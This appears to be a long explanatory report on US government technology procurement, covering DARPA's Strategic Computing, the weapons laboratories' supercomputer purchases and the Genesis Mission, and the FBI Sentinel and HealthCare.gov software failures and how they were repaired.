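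MOSIS, a chip-making service at the University of Southern California, was less dramatic but lasted longer. Conway and Carver Mead of Caltech had worked out standard design rules for chips, so that people without a factory could design them. Researchers and students could send MOSIS a design over the network and get back a working chip within weeks. MOSIS put several designs on each silicon wafer so that users could share the cost. The service began in 1979, before Strategic Computing, but the program supported it through the 1980s and helped train a generation of chip designers. MOSIS never became a commercial business, and DARPA kept paying for it as a public good.

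### Eight management schemes in ten years

The program was built as a pyramid, so somebody had to make its layers fit together. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted long.

| Source of the scheme | Idea | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA tradition | Take high risks for high gains | Gave no guidance on connecting projects |
| Robert Kahn | Follow promising research, with the plan mostly in Kahn's head | Kahn left in 1985 |
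| Robert Cooper | Work towards applications with dates | Cooper left in 1985 |
| Lynn Conway | Combine Kahn's approach with Cooper's | Conway clashed with Kahn and left in 1985 |
| Ronald Ohlander | Make one AI contractor responsible for combining the components | Ohlander left, and successors did not follow it through |
| Saul Amarel | Reunite the offices for research and applications | Budget crises took up much of Amarel's time |
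| Jack Schwartz | Back whatever is advancing and drop the rest | Money moved from AI software to computers |
| Stephen Squires | Raise funding in steps as a technology proves itself | Parallel computers advanced, and machine intelligence dropped out of the goals |

Turnover among DARPA's directors made this worse. The agency had seven in the period, one of them temporary. The first Bush administration removed Craig Fields as director in 1990, after DARPA put money into an American company that was talking to Japanese investors. Competitors complained, and the White House opposed anything that looked like the government picking winners.

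Most of the schemes were reasonable on their own terms. Schwartz, for example, saw no point in spending heavily on expert systems that were making little progress. But the applications could not work without expert systems, so dropping the slowest components meant giving up the original goal.

DARPA's program-manager model added to the difficulty. The Good Science Project notes that the managers of the three applications had no authority over the colleagues who funded the computers and speech software they were waiting for. Managers were used to choosing their own projects, which worked well for separate research but badly for a system whose parts had to work together.

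Budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 also hurt Strategic Computing. Many computer scientists thought nobody could make the missile-defence program's software reliable, but Reagan protected that program, so the cuts fell more heavily on others. Cooper had already transferred DARPA's work on gallium arsenide chips, a large part of the pyramid's second layer, to missile defence.

Better management would probably not have produced an intelligent machine, however. Roland and Shiman compare the program with the Apollo moon landings, where engineers could plan the whole system because its components existed or were within reach. Strategic Computing researchers still had to invent the most important parts and could not predict when they would succeed. Steadier managers might have kept the land vehicle project from pursuing demonstrations and told Congress sooner that the goal was out of reach.

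### Thinking Machines and the 1993 audit

By 1990 Squires was the last of the program's early managers still at DARPA, and his main interest was speed. Engineers expected single processors to reach physical limits, so he backed computers with hundreds or thousands of processors. The best known were the Connection Machine, from the start-up Thinking Machines, and Intel's Touchstone series. GAO judged that DARPA's support had been critical to several of these designs at a time when most scientists ignored parallel computing and few manufacturers offered it.

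The machines were very hard to program. Users often had to specify how the processors should exchange data, and had to track down errors that appeared in one run and vanished in the next. By 1993 the machines had beaten conventional supercomputers on only a few applications. One NASA official told GAO's auditors that he had heard the latest Connection Machine called everything from "terrific" to "atrocious", but had seen no measurements.

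DARPA also helped laboratories get the machines. It paid for some itself, and other agencies bought many of the rest through its contracts. This avoided the normal purchasing process, which could take two or three years, long enough for a newer generation to go on sale. DARPA's programs placed 44 Intel computers and 24 from Thinking Machines, but made no major purchase from those companies' main rivals at the time, whose development work it had not funded. Researchers and industry representatives told the auditors that two or three machines at important sites would have been enough to test a prototype.

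*GAO Criticizes ARPA on Architecture Research* (Osuna and Weingarten, 1993) reports that GAO concluded DARPA was not justified in limiting its purchases to the companies it had backed, but cleared the agency of serious misconduct. Thierer fears something similar from government investment in AI. DARPA owned no part of either company, but its purchases made it harder for researchers to get access to competing designs.

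GAO's audit used the phrase "overemphasizing hardware" to summarize outside experts' opinion of DARPA, though Roland and Shiman present it as GAO's own accusation. GAO did agree that software was too primitive to make the machines useful, and recommended spending more on it. DARPA's 1993 budget had $119.5 million for computing systems and $49.7 million for software and algorithms, although the first figure may include some of the software that runs the machines. DARPA answered that it already funded most of the prominent software researchers. The auditors replied that this spending had not yet given scientists stable, reliable machines to work on. They wanted DARPA to fund promising software to an advanced stage, as it did with hardware, instead of mainly funding early research.

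Squires lost his job in August 1993, three months after the audit. A year later Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy, and it survived only as a software business. About 90% of its computers had gone to federal agencies or defence contractors, according to *Computer technology*, John Alic's 2003 Issues in Science and Technology review of Roland and Shiman's book. Some observers thought DARPA's support had kept the company from learning what commercial customers wanted. That is plausible, since Intel received similar support without harm but had many other customers and products. The French state had the same problem with CII, whose large computers also depended on public orders.

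### Whether it failed

Strategic Computing ended on June 30, 1993, with little notice. DARPA had already moved its computing money towards a new program for scientific problems such as climate modelling, which needed raw speed more than reasoning. Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing "failed for want of connection", because the parts never came together as a system. But they think it probably spent its money as effectively as any government research program, and more effectively than most.

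In a review in Issues in Science and Technology, Alic calls the word "failure" misleading because no single yardstick fits a mixture of research and development whose aims had to change as people learned more. Alic adds that new military systems take 15 or 20 years to reach the field, so 2003 was too early to judge. Alic found the book's verdict unclear and noticed that it overlooked a reason DARPA chose gallium arsenide: the Pentagon had given another program a near-monopoly on research into silicon chips.

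Disagreement over whether the program succeeded is mostly about what to measure. DARPA promised Congress machine intelligence and three working applications, and it delivered one of the three. By that standard the program failed, and later successes don't change this because they came from separate components, not from the planned system. As a fund for computing research it did well, especially in parallel computing, where few others were investing. It deserves less credit for speech recognition, because IBM had kept working on that when DARPA stopped.

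Roland and Shiman direct some of their strongest criticism at the lack of any official review. They argue that agencies promise too much to get money for uncertain research, and then have a strong incentive to obscure what happened. DARPA stopped publishing annual reports on the program after 1988. Officials told GAO that researchers had been using the reports to decide what to propose, and that DARPA wanted more original ideas. But the decision made it harder for outsiders to see that the goal had changed, and Congress never asked for a full account of the $1 billion.

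## Supercomputers at the US nuclear-weapons laboratories and the Genesis Mission

Unlike DARPA, which did not have to use the computers it paid for, the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons use theirs. The Energy Department has funded their computing continuously since the mid-1990s. These laboratories and the department's other research centers now do much of the work in the Genesis Mission, a federal program to apply AI to science. They have a long record of buying advanced computers and are now trying to get AI from private suppliers too.

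### Weapons that nobody could test

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992, and President George H. W. Bush began a moratorium. Three years later President Clinton announced that the country would maintain its weapons without testing them (Russell, 2015, *'ASCI' Turns 20; David Turek Offers IBM Retrospective*). The directors of the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, tell the president every year whether the weapons are still safe and reliable, and tests had been their best evidence. The laboratories also could not certify new designs without tests, so old weapons would stay in service longer than planned while their parts aged.

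Nuclear-weapons designers had used computers since 1945, but mostly to plan tests and interpret the results. In 1995 the Department of Energy set up the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) to make simulation good enough to replace nuclear tests. ASCI had no connection with DARPA's Strategic Computing program.

This needed far more computing power, mainly because a weapon with defects has to be simulated in three dimensions. A weapon in perfect condition is roughly symmetrical, so a two-dimensional slice can often represent the whole, but a crack or a corroded patch breaks the symmetry. A grid with 1,000 cells along each side has a million cells in two dimensions and a billion in three. Doubling the detail in three dimensions requires eight times as many cells and twice as many time steps, so the work grows about sixteenfold.

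The planners wanted computers that could do 100 trillion calculations a second, 10,000 times faster than those used to design the original weapons. They wanted the computers by 2004 because the people who had designed and tested the weapons were retiring, and the department needed those people to check the models.

ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia, passed one trillion calculations a second in 1996. IBM's ASC Purple at Livermore reached a peak of 100 trillion in 2005, a year after the target date. *Delivering Insight* (Larzelere, 2009) concludes that the program met all its major goals in its first ten years. Larzelere helped lead the program and Livermore commissioned the history, so the book is a sympathetic source.

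In *DOE Needs to Improve Oversight of the $5 Billion Strategic Computing Initiative* (1999), GAO found that the program had hundreds of milestones, most with no definition of success, and could not tell which ones had been met. The estimated cost for fiscal years 1996 to 2001 had risen from $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion, partly because the department had estimated costs poorly. Suppliers had delivered most of the hardware on time, but some of it had not passed every acceptance test.

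Anyone could check whether the program met its speed target, but the simulations are harder to judge. The program was meant to avoid the need to explode nuclear weapons, and the United States exploded none in the 30 years after 1992. Scientists could therefore compare their models only with data from the 1,000 or so earlier tests and with laboratory experiments that reproduce parts of an explosion. Those comparisons are strong evidence that the models are accurate for weapons close to ones already tested, and weaker evidence for anything new.

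### The contractor-operated laboratory in practice

The government owns the weapons laboratories' sites and equipment, and contractors employ the staff. The University of California ran Livermore throughout ASCI's first decade. Companies have run Sandia, first AT&T, then Lockheed Martin and now Honeywell. The Energy Department sets the mission, repays the contractor's costs and adds a fee that depends partly on performance. Because the scientists are not civil servants, the contractor has more freedom over hiring and pay than a government agency does.

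The government can also replace the operator without breaking up the laboratory. In 2003, after management scandals at Los Alamos, the department decided to seek competing bids to run the laboratory for the first time since 1943. A company that included the University of California as a partner won the contract, took over in 2006 and kept most of the staff.

A drawback is that the department may know less than the laboratories it funds. In 1998 the department's 42 supercomputers ran at an average of 59% of capacity while it planned to buy five more, according to Nextgov's *GAO* (1998). Some idle time is unavoidable, because a job that needs a whole machine has to wait until smaller jobs finish. But GAO (1998) found that the laboratories did not keep usage data systematically and that the department's chief information officer did not oversee purchases. A year later GAO recommended tracking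 the cost of each ASCI project, but the department refused because it considered its existing systems adequate.

### How a laboratory buys a supercomputer

The laboratories' purchasing method has changed in detail since ASCI, but it now has roughly six steps.

1. **State the need.** Scientists work out what their own programs must be able to do, and the laboratory publishes the requirements with sample programs for bidders to run. Laboratories often buy together. In April 2018 Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore asked for bids on up to three machines, for as much as $1.8 billion in all.
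2. **Pay for early engineering.** Years before an order, the department shares the cost of developing parts that companies would not develop as quickly alone. In 2017 a program called PathForward gave six companies $258 million, and they had to cover at least 40% of the total cost themselves.
3. **Sign a contract with targets.** The supplier commits to speeds on the laboratory's sample programs, and the laboratory pays in stages.
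4. **Test early hardware.** The supplier delivers small versions of the machine, and engineers from both sides adapt the laboratory's programs to it.
5. **Accept or reject.** The laboratory checks that every component works, that its programs run as fast as promised and that the machine stays up under a normal workload. It can withhold payment until the machine passes.
6. **Write the software.** The laboratory's own staff do this throughout, since no company sells a program that simulates an ageing warhead. The codes in the program's 25-year record by the Department of Energy (2022) include SPARC, which Sandia wrote to simulate a warhead re-entering the atmosphere.

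A laboratory that follows all six steps is a fully informed buyer, unlike the Air Force with SAGE, because the people who specify and test the computer will also use it.

Livermore's El Capitan, which now runs simulations for the nuclear stockpile, is an example of this method. Livermore ordered it in August 2019 from Cray, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) bought soon afterwards. The contract was worth about $600 million and called for a peak speed of 1.5 exaflops (1.5 billion billion calculations a second). Livermore waited to choose the processors until March 2020, when it could compare newer chips. It then chose AMD's and raised the expected peak above 2 exaflops.

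The first parts of El Capitan arrived in mid-2023, some months late. In November 2024 it reached 1.74 exaflops on the standard benchmark, out of a theoretical peak of 2.79, and was the fastest computer in the world at the time. It began classified work in 2025, more than a year after the original date for regular use. Livermore accepted a delay and got a much faster machine than it had first ordered.

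| | Frontier | El Capitan | Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Oak Ridge | Livermore | Argonne |
| Main suppliers | Cray/HPE and AMD | Cray/HPE and AMD | Intel and Cray/HPE |
| First contract | May 2019 | August 2019 | April 2015 |
| Approximate price | $600 million | $600 million | $500 million, after changes |
| First planned delivery | 2021 | Late 2022 | 2018 |
| First benchmark above 1 exaflop | 1.10, May 2022 | 1.74, November 2024 | 1.01, May 2024 |
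| Power during that test | 21 megawatts | 30 megawatts | 39 megawatts |

A supercomputer can set a benchmark record before it is ready for general use. In 2022, Frontier became the first computer on the public ranking to pass one exaflop, but later that year hardware faults were still interrupting it every few hours. Oak Ridge did not open it to all its users until April 2023.

### Aurora's lost years

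Aurora is a civilian machine, but Argonne bought it by much the same method, and the purchase went badly. The 2015 contract with Intel called for a 180-petaflop (0.18-exaflop) computer in 2018 for about $200 million. In 2017 Intel dropped the processor that Aurora depended on, and the department changed the order to an exaflop machine for 2021. Intel then had trouble manufacturing the replacement chips and fell behind again. In late 2021 it announced a $300 million charge on its federal business, which analysts linked to Aurora.

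Intel finished installing Aurora in June 2023, and Argonne opened it to researchers in January 2025. It used about twice as much electricity per calculation as Oak Ridge's Frontier, which was ordered four years after Aurora but entered use almost two years before it.

Argonne's staff knew exactly what they wanted and could test whether they had it, but they still depended on Intel, which was unable to make the chip. The United States still had an exaflop computer in 2022 because the department had asked for different designs from different suppliers. MITI took the same approach when it supported several rival chip makers, but France did not with CII.

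### Paying for the software

Between 2016 and 2024 the Department of Energy spent about $1.8 billion on the Exascale Computing Project, not including the price of the machines. The project was meant to provide the technology for the new computers and a set of scientific programs that could use them, according to the department's *ASCR@40*. More than 1,000 researchers adapted about two dozen applications, in subjects such as climate, earthquakes and fusion, and produced some 70 shared software tools.

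The project chose 11 applications and required at least half of them to run 50 times faster than on the leading computers of 2016. It met this target, and several applications ran more than 100 times faster. Frontier was about 60 times faster than Oak Ridge's leading machine of 2016, so meeting the target mostly required software that could keep up with the hardware. That was still an achievement, because GAO had complained about DARPA in 1993 that scientists could rarely get the promised speed out of parallel computers. The larger gains needed better mathematical methods as well as faster chips.

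The early engineering money also seems to have been well spent. The Exascale Computing Project's *“Forward” Projects Boost U.S. Leadership in Advanced Computing and Artificial Intelligence* credits this funding with speeding up technology the machines needed. The project was assessing its own program, and AMD and Nvidia had strong commercial reasons to build faster chips anyway. But the companies sold related chips to other customers, which spread the cost of development. Japan's ICOT had no such customers for its logic machines.

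### A year of the Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025, to double the productivity of American research within ten years. Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, directs it. The main product is supposed to be a platform that connects the laboratories' supercomputers with scientific data, AI models and automated experiments. According to the American Institute of Physics, researchers will use the platform to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses.

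In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in commitments to the Genesis Mission from over 15 federal agencies (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). The total combines research awards with funding plans, and much of it depends on future budgets. AIP reported that the Energy Department's share of the July research awards was over $250 million. The Defense Department expected to commit more than $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion after that.

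Gil said the department had received more than 5,000 proposals, two and a half times its previous record, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). The department chose 278, about one in 18. Universities led 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest was a $60 million project to use AI to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. In October the department announced 12 larger awards worth $159 million and six smaller ones, and put the first year's total at 297 projects. One of the 12 will simulate a fusion device that the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission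 Awards* (2026).

Companies had also pledged $2.4 billion by October 11, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Most of this is AI tools and computing credits, so its value depends on what the companies would otherwise have charged. In July, OpenAI offered researchers up to $10 million of use for $2.5 million (OpenAI, 2026, *Advancing the next era of national science*). A company offering a 75% discount gives up much less than the list price and may gain long-term customers.

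After a year, Gil described the aim as an "Internet of Science" in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The numbers so far mostly count awards, pledges and partners, which measure effort. At a June hearing, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright how the department would measure a doubling of productivity. Wright suggested the speed of drug discovery, or getting $2 trillion worth of research for $1 trillion.

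An auditor could not use either suggestion as a test. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, makes a similar criticism. The executive order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, but that project had one goal, and Genesis started with 26. The institute wanted the department to choose a handful with measurable results. The stockpile program had vague milestones too, but it had one clear purpose and laboratory directors who had to answer for the weapons every year. Few Genesis projects have a user with that kind of responsibility.

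### The laboratories do not train frontier models

The laboratories depend on private developers for frontier AI. In 2025 the Department of Energy signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*). OpenAI has installed its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that all three weapons laboratories share. Google Cloud promised tens of thousands of laboratory users a year of access to its Gemini models. Reflection AI, a start-up that releases its models' weights, is also to supply models, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

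Laboratory scientists do train their own models, but these are specialised tools, such as ones that predict how a material behaves. Staff from all 17 of the department's laboratories are building a shared library of them.

The mission is relying on a company, the start-up Arcee AI, even for its own general model. Genesis-Science-1 is a planned open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. According to *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*, Arcee AI is responsible for finding the computing power, preparing the data and training the model. The laboratories supply scientific material, define the tasks and judge the results. This division of work is similar to the one for supercomputers, which suppliers build and the laboratories test.

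The Department of Energy has a practical reason to want open weights. According to its *About Genesis-Science-1*, a laboratory may need to run a model on its own closed network, keep the same version for years and adapt it to a narrow field. A developer that offers its model only over the internet can change or withdraw it at any time. Arcee's largest earlier model had 400 billion parameters, so the company has some experience with large models. But it is much smaller than the leading developers, and nothing suggests that Genesis-Science-1 will match their best models.

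### Whose money is it?

Some members of Congress and scientists say the mission takes money from other research. *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, called it a "Genesis tax" on the department's other programs. Wright answered that the mission takes nothing from those programs because AI tools are useful in every field. Gil has rejected reports that his office diverts research money to the mission.

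Foster asked where the money came from, but Wright's answer is about who benefits from it. The Institute for Progress partly supports the critics. It found that most of the early funding came out of the department's regular budget, including money for work that the Office of Science was already paying for. The exceptions were $150 million for civilian work and $115 million for the nuclear-weapons side in a 2025 budget law. Some of the regular money may have gone to much the same researchers under a new name, in which case the loss to other science would be smaller than the totals suggest.

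The 2027 budget request helped the critics' case. It would have cut the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, or 13%, and given $1.2 billion to a new office for AI and quantum computing, according to Zhang's *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (2026). Zhang says the $1.2 billion would come from unspent funds for hydrogen projects, but the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* describes it as money moved from the Office of Science. The House spending bill instead raised the Office of Science's budget to $8.53 billion and gave the new office nothing. Gil has said that the mission needs more money from Congress and a law of its own to survive changes of government.

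### An informed buyer with less leverage

The new office was to support three AI supercomputers, called Lux, Equinox and Solstice. Oak Ridge and Argonne are acquiring them on different terms from El Capitan's. AMD, Nvidia and Oracle provide machines and capital, and share the computing time with the department. This gets computers into the laboratories sooner than a purchase that takes five years or more, and it gives the suppliers a much larger say over the design and use of the machines.

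The Department of Energy has less influence over the design of its computers than it used to. For years it was one of the few customers for the largest computers, so suppliers would redesign parts to suit it. Now private AI developers spend far more on computing than the department does. The Institute for Progress doubts that the department should try to lead in AI computing, and suggests that it instead coordinate others and take on early risks. The institute also notes that China recently took the lead in conventional supercomputing, the laboratories' traditional strength.

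With AI models, the laboratories can still do the parts of their supercomputer-buying method that depend on their own expertise. More than 1,000 scientists from nine laboratories have tried OpenAI's models on problems from their fields and reported what went wrong, and OpenAI has promised some laboratory leaders early access to new models. But the laboratories did not set the models' specifications or pay for their early engineering, and they cannot withhold final payment if a model falls short. They can only choose another supplier, which is what saved the department when Aurora was late.

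That choice is useful only if the laboratories keep testing several models on the same work. Google's free access lasts one year. When it ends, a laboratory that has built its procedures around Gemini alone will find it hard to refuse Google's price.

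## Two US federal software failures and how they were repaired

The weapons laboratories can test the computers they buy because their own scientists use them. Most federal agencies have far fewer technical staff and hire companies to write software for ordinary jobs such as storing files or taking applications. The FBI's case-file system and the insurance website HealthCare.gov are two of the best-documented failures of such software, and in both cases a differently run team then got it working. Because the agency and the purpose stayed the same, comparing the work before and after the change gives better evidence than comparing unrelated programs.

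### The Virtual Case File

In 2001 the FBI still kept its official case records on paper. Its electronic system, Automated Case Support, dated from 1995, and agents had to go through 12 screens to upload one document. Congress had provided $379.8 million for a three-year modernization program called Trilogy, which covered new computers, new networks and better investigative software.

Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) won the software contract in June 2001, and its first task was to put a web interface on the old system. After the September 11 attacks, the FBI decided this was not enough and asked for an entirely new system, the Virtual Case File, to replace paper files. FBI staff and contractors did not work out the concept until the first half of 2002. One project manager estimated that Trilogy's scope grew by about 80%, according to the Justice Department Office of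 the Inspector General's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Project* (2005).

The FBI wanted to start quickly and could not say exactly what it needed, so it used a cost-plus contract, which repaid SAIC's costs and added a fee. The contract required only SAIC's best effort. It had no milestones, no points at which the FBI would decide whether to continue, and no penalties for lateness. In about three years, 15 people held key FBI technology posts on Trilogy, including five permanent or acting chief information officers.

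SAIC delivered a first version on schedule in December 2003, but the FBI rejected it because it did not work as a case-management system. The next month the FBI brought in outside engineers, who found 37 basic design flaws. For example, each server's backup sat directly beneath it, so one spilled can of soda could knock out both. The engineers thought the FBI should have had enough engineering skill from the start to act as an "educated consumer". By the time the FBI had something to test, the money was nearly gone, because all but about $2 million of the software's $170 million budget belonged to fiscal years that had already ended.

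The Justice Department had also told the FBI to fit Trilogy's parts together itself, although nobody at the bureau had done such work. In late 2003 the FBI finally hired an integrator, SAIC, whose own software was the part in trouble. In January 2005 an FBI official said that SAIC had completed only a tenth of the planned capability, according to Nextgov's *Audit faults VCF management* (2005). The FBI ended the project that March.

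### Sentinel

The FBI announced a replacement, Sentinel, in the same month. In March 2006 it gave Lockheed Martin a $305 million contract as part of a $425 million project due to finish in December 2009. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Sentinel Audit II* pointed out that the FBI had used the same type of cost-plus contract as before.

Sentinel was better planned than the Virtual Case File, since each of its four phases had to deliver something usable, but it also fell behind. In December 2009 Lockheed Martin delivered a segment with only three of the eight electronic forms the FBI expected, and agents who tested it gave overwhelmingly negative reviews. By August 2010 the FBI had spent about $405 million of a budget that had grown to $451 million, but Lockheed Martin had finished only two of the four phases. The nonprofit MITRE estimated that finishing the project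 would take another six years and $351 million.

The FBI had already ordered Lockheed Martin to stop work on the remaining phases in July, and in October it took over the development itself. The official behind the change had hired a former colleague from the investment bank Lehman Brothers as chief technology officer, according to InformationWeek's *FBI Sentinel Case Management System Actually Over Budget*. Lockheed Martin's staff on the project fell from about 135 to 10. The new team had 55 positions, filled by FBI employees and contractors, and the FBI now dealt directly with Lockheed Martin's subcontractors. So the FBI now directed the work, but companies still did much of it.

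The team worked in two-week "sprints". It divided the remaining work into 3,093 points and counted how many it finished in each sprint, which made delays visible while there was still time to react. By August 2011 the team had used 88% of its planned time and finished 50% of the work. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Status of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Implementation of the Sentinel Project* (2011) used the team's average pace to project completion in June 2012, although FBI officials were still aiming for January. Sentinel opened to all users on July 1, 2012.

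| | Virtual Case File | Sentinel, Lockheed Martin leading | Sentinel, FBI leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June 2001 to March 2005 | March 2006 to July 2010 | October 2010 to July 2012 |
| Cost | $170 million | About $405 million | About $38 million, without FBI salaries and some hardware |
| Result | Never replaced the old system | Two of four phases | In daily use across the FBI |

The $38 million understates the cost of the FBI's own work. It excludes $6.2 million for extra hardware, which the FBI needed after the system crashed twice in a four-hour trial with 743 users. It also excludes FBI salaries, which the bureau put at about $30 million, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Interim Report on the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Implementation of the Sentinel* (2012). Adding both brings the total to about $75 million, still only a fifth of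 MITRE's estimate.

But MITRE had estimated the cost of the original plan, and the FBI built less. It dropped some functions, moved others to different systems and kept the 1995 system running because it did not transfer all the old files. It also started with the parts that Lockheed Martin had built. The comparison therefore supports the more modest conclusion that a team that understood the work could decide what to leave out, and could finish in 21 months something two contractors had not finished in nine years.

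Users had mixed opinions of Sentinel. In a survey for the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Status of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Sentinel Program* (2014), most respondents thought the system had helped the FBI do its job. But only 42% of those who used its search function said they often got the results they needed, and most special agents said the system made them less productive, mainly because they now had to index their own documents.

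The in-house team also resisted outside checks. The FBI limited what its independent reviewers could see, saying the reviewers would distract the developers. The team did not document that finished pieces had passed the required tests, so the inspector general could not confirm the reported progress. Sentinel turned out well anyway, but letting a government team evaluate its own work is riskier when a hidden flaw could do serious harm.

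### HealthCare.gov before the launch

The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, called for an online marketplace in every state, which the federal government would run if the state did not. The first version of HealthCare.gov only let people look up insurance plans. A small team from the health department (HHS) and the White House built it in three months for about $17 million, and it ran smoothly from July 2010. Staff later thought this success had led them to underestimate how hard the full site would be to build. The full site had to check identity, income and citizenship with other agencies, calculate subsidies and send enrolments to insurers.

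In January 2011 HHS gave that job to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the two big public health insurance programs. CMS signed 60 contracts with 33 companies, according to an audit summary republished by the research blog beSpacific. CGI Federal built the core of the site, and QSSI built the account system and the hub that exchanged data with other agencies. Only 16 pre-approved companies could bid for the core contract. Four did, and CMS found only CGI Federal's proposal technically acceptable.

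Nobody at CMS was clearly in charge of the project. When investigators for the HHS Office of Inspector General (2017) asked who had led it, staff named four different divisions and several posts that had been vacant. CMS's technical managers thought the agency itself was the lead integrator, responsible for making all the parts work together, but no one had defined that role, and few people at CMS had experience integrating anything so large.

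CMS also made technical decisions that it was poorly equipped to make. In January 2012 it told CGI Federal to use a MarkLogic database, even though CGI Federal had warned that its staff did not know the product and that the choice could delay the site. CGI Federal never got enough MarkLogic specialists. The database alone was not the problem, because QSSI hired enough specialists and used it without the same trouble.

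Policy decisions also came late. CMS did not know until early 2013 which states would use the federal site, and it kept changing the requirements during that year. William Woods of GAO counted about 40 cases in which CMS staff had improperly authorized extra work on the core system.

The parts arrived so late that CMS never ran a full end-to-end test, in which testers use the site as a customer would, from creating an account to choosing a plan. The whole can fail even when each part passes its own tests, because one part may send data that the next cannot handle or may be too slow for the traffic. Some operations on the site, for example, sent the database more than 100 requests when one or two should have been enough.

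Four and a half days before the launch, CMS technical staff found that the site could handle far fewer users than planned. They asked the hosting company to double capacity in 72 hours, and the company flew in equipment intended for other customers. Hardly anyone at CMS seriously discussed a delay. Some staff believed the law required an October 1 launch, but it required only that insurance coverage start by January 1, 2014.

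### Six enrolments and two months of repairs

HealthCare.gov opened on October 1, 2013, and began to fail within two hours. About 250,000 people were using it at once, five times the number CMS had expected. By the end of the day, six people had chosen a plan.

The account system was the first obstacle. Visitors had to create an account before seeing any plans, but QSSI had expected people to be able to browse without one and had built the system for less traffic. The bottleneck also kept engineers from reaching the faults behind it. Each contractor could monitor only its own part of the site, and CGI Federal and QSSI ran separate command centers in different states. A government shutdown that began the same morning kept most of CMS's marketplace staff home for 16 days.

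CMS then brought in outside experts, including engineers from technology companies, and made QSSI the lead integrator. According to the HHS inspector general, the repair depended on changes in how people worked. CMS employees and contractors formed a single "badgeless" team in which employer and job title did not matter, measured the performance of the whole site, and prioritized the most important faults. Within two months the site could handle heavy use, and 5.4 million people had chosen a plan by the end of the first enrolment period.

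In August 2013 CMS increased its own technical staff on the project from 51 to 111. This had little effect because the new staff did not know the system and nobody could direct them across all the contracts. One CMS official said afterwards, "CMS didn't need a technological surge, we needed an organizational surge."

CMS still had trouble managing contracts after the repair. In January 2014 it replaced CGI Federal with another company under a $91 million contract, whose cost had risen to more than $175 million by June, partly because CMS kept adding requirements. According to GAO, CMS had withheld only about $267,000 of CGI Federal's $12.5 million in fees.

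### Why the agencies found out so late

Neither agency could describe the product in enough detail to hold a supplier to it, so both agreed to pay for the supplier's work rather than for a finished product. They then had to rely on the supplier's account of progress. The FBI's scheduler did not know the planning tool SAIC used and so could not check its schedule, although the FBI disputed this. A month before the HealthCare.gov launch, CMS leaders asked for a live demonstration and got still images of the software. The FBI had no test outside its supplier's control until the software was delivered, and CMS had none until launch day.

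An informed buyer would have demanded working pieces early and tested them. Missing expertise only partly explains HealthCare.gov's failure, though, because CMS had paid people who understood the problems. CMS received 18 documented warnings between July 2011 and July 2013, including 11 technical reports from one firm. Those 11 reports went only to technical staff, and a consultancy's advice on management went only to senior officials. The people who understood the software had no authority to change the plan, and the senior officials who could change it did not understand how bad things were. The team that repaired the site after launch had both the knowledge and the backing to use it, as did the FBI's technology chiefs after 2010.

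The repair teams also benefited from the clear priorities that followed a public failure and from inheriting software that partly worked. Building either system from the beginning would have been much harder while Congress, the courts and the states were still changing its purpose. Skilled staff cannot make a minister decide sooner, but they can explain the consequences of a late decision.

### What became of the government's own software teams

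The Obama administration tried to make this kind of help permanent. In 2014 it created the US Digital Service, a White House unit that lent engineers to agencies. Its first head was Mikey Dickerson, a former Google engineer who had worked on the HealthCare.gov repair. The same year, the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, set up 18F, a team that built software for agencies and helped them buy it well.

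Both teams lost that role within weeks of President Trump's return. On January 20, 2025, Trump renamed the Digital Service the US DOGE Service and made it the base for DOGE, the cost-cutting drive that Elon Musk led. In February the administration dismissed about 40 of the renamed service's staff, and 21 others resigned together in protest. On March 1 the General Services Administration closed 18F. DOGE hired its own software engineers but used them largely to find contracts, grants and jobs to cut.

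The government soon began recruiting again. In December 2025 its human resources agency, the Office of Personnel Management, announced the US Tech Force, a program to hire about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms. Technology companies agreed to help train them and to consider them for jobs afterwards.

It is hard to measure what agencies lost when the older teams closed, because bad software projects can take years to fail. The Virtual Case File took more than three years to go from contract to cancellation, so software that agencies ordered badly in 2025 may not fail until 2028. But the closures showed how quickly a new administration can dismantle this kind of expertise, whereas the weapons laboratories' contractors have kept theirs through many changes of president.

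The Tech Force can fill only part of the gap. A two-year term would have covered the FBI's 21 months of work on Sentinel, but not the six years from Sentinel's first contract to its release. Junior programmers can write code and find faults, but rejecting a large contractor's design takes experience and seniority. It may also be harder for people who hope to work for such a company next.

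## Language models built by states since 2021

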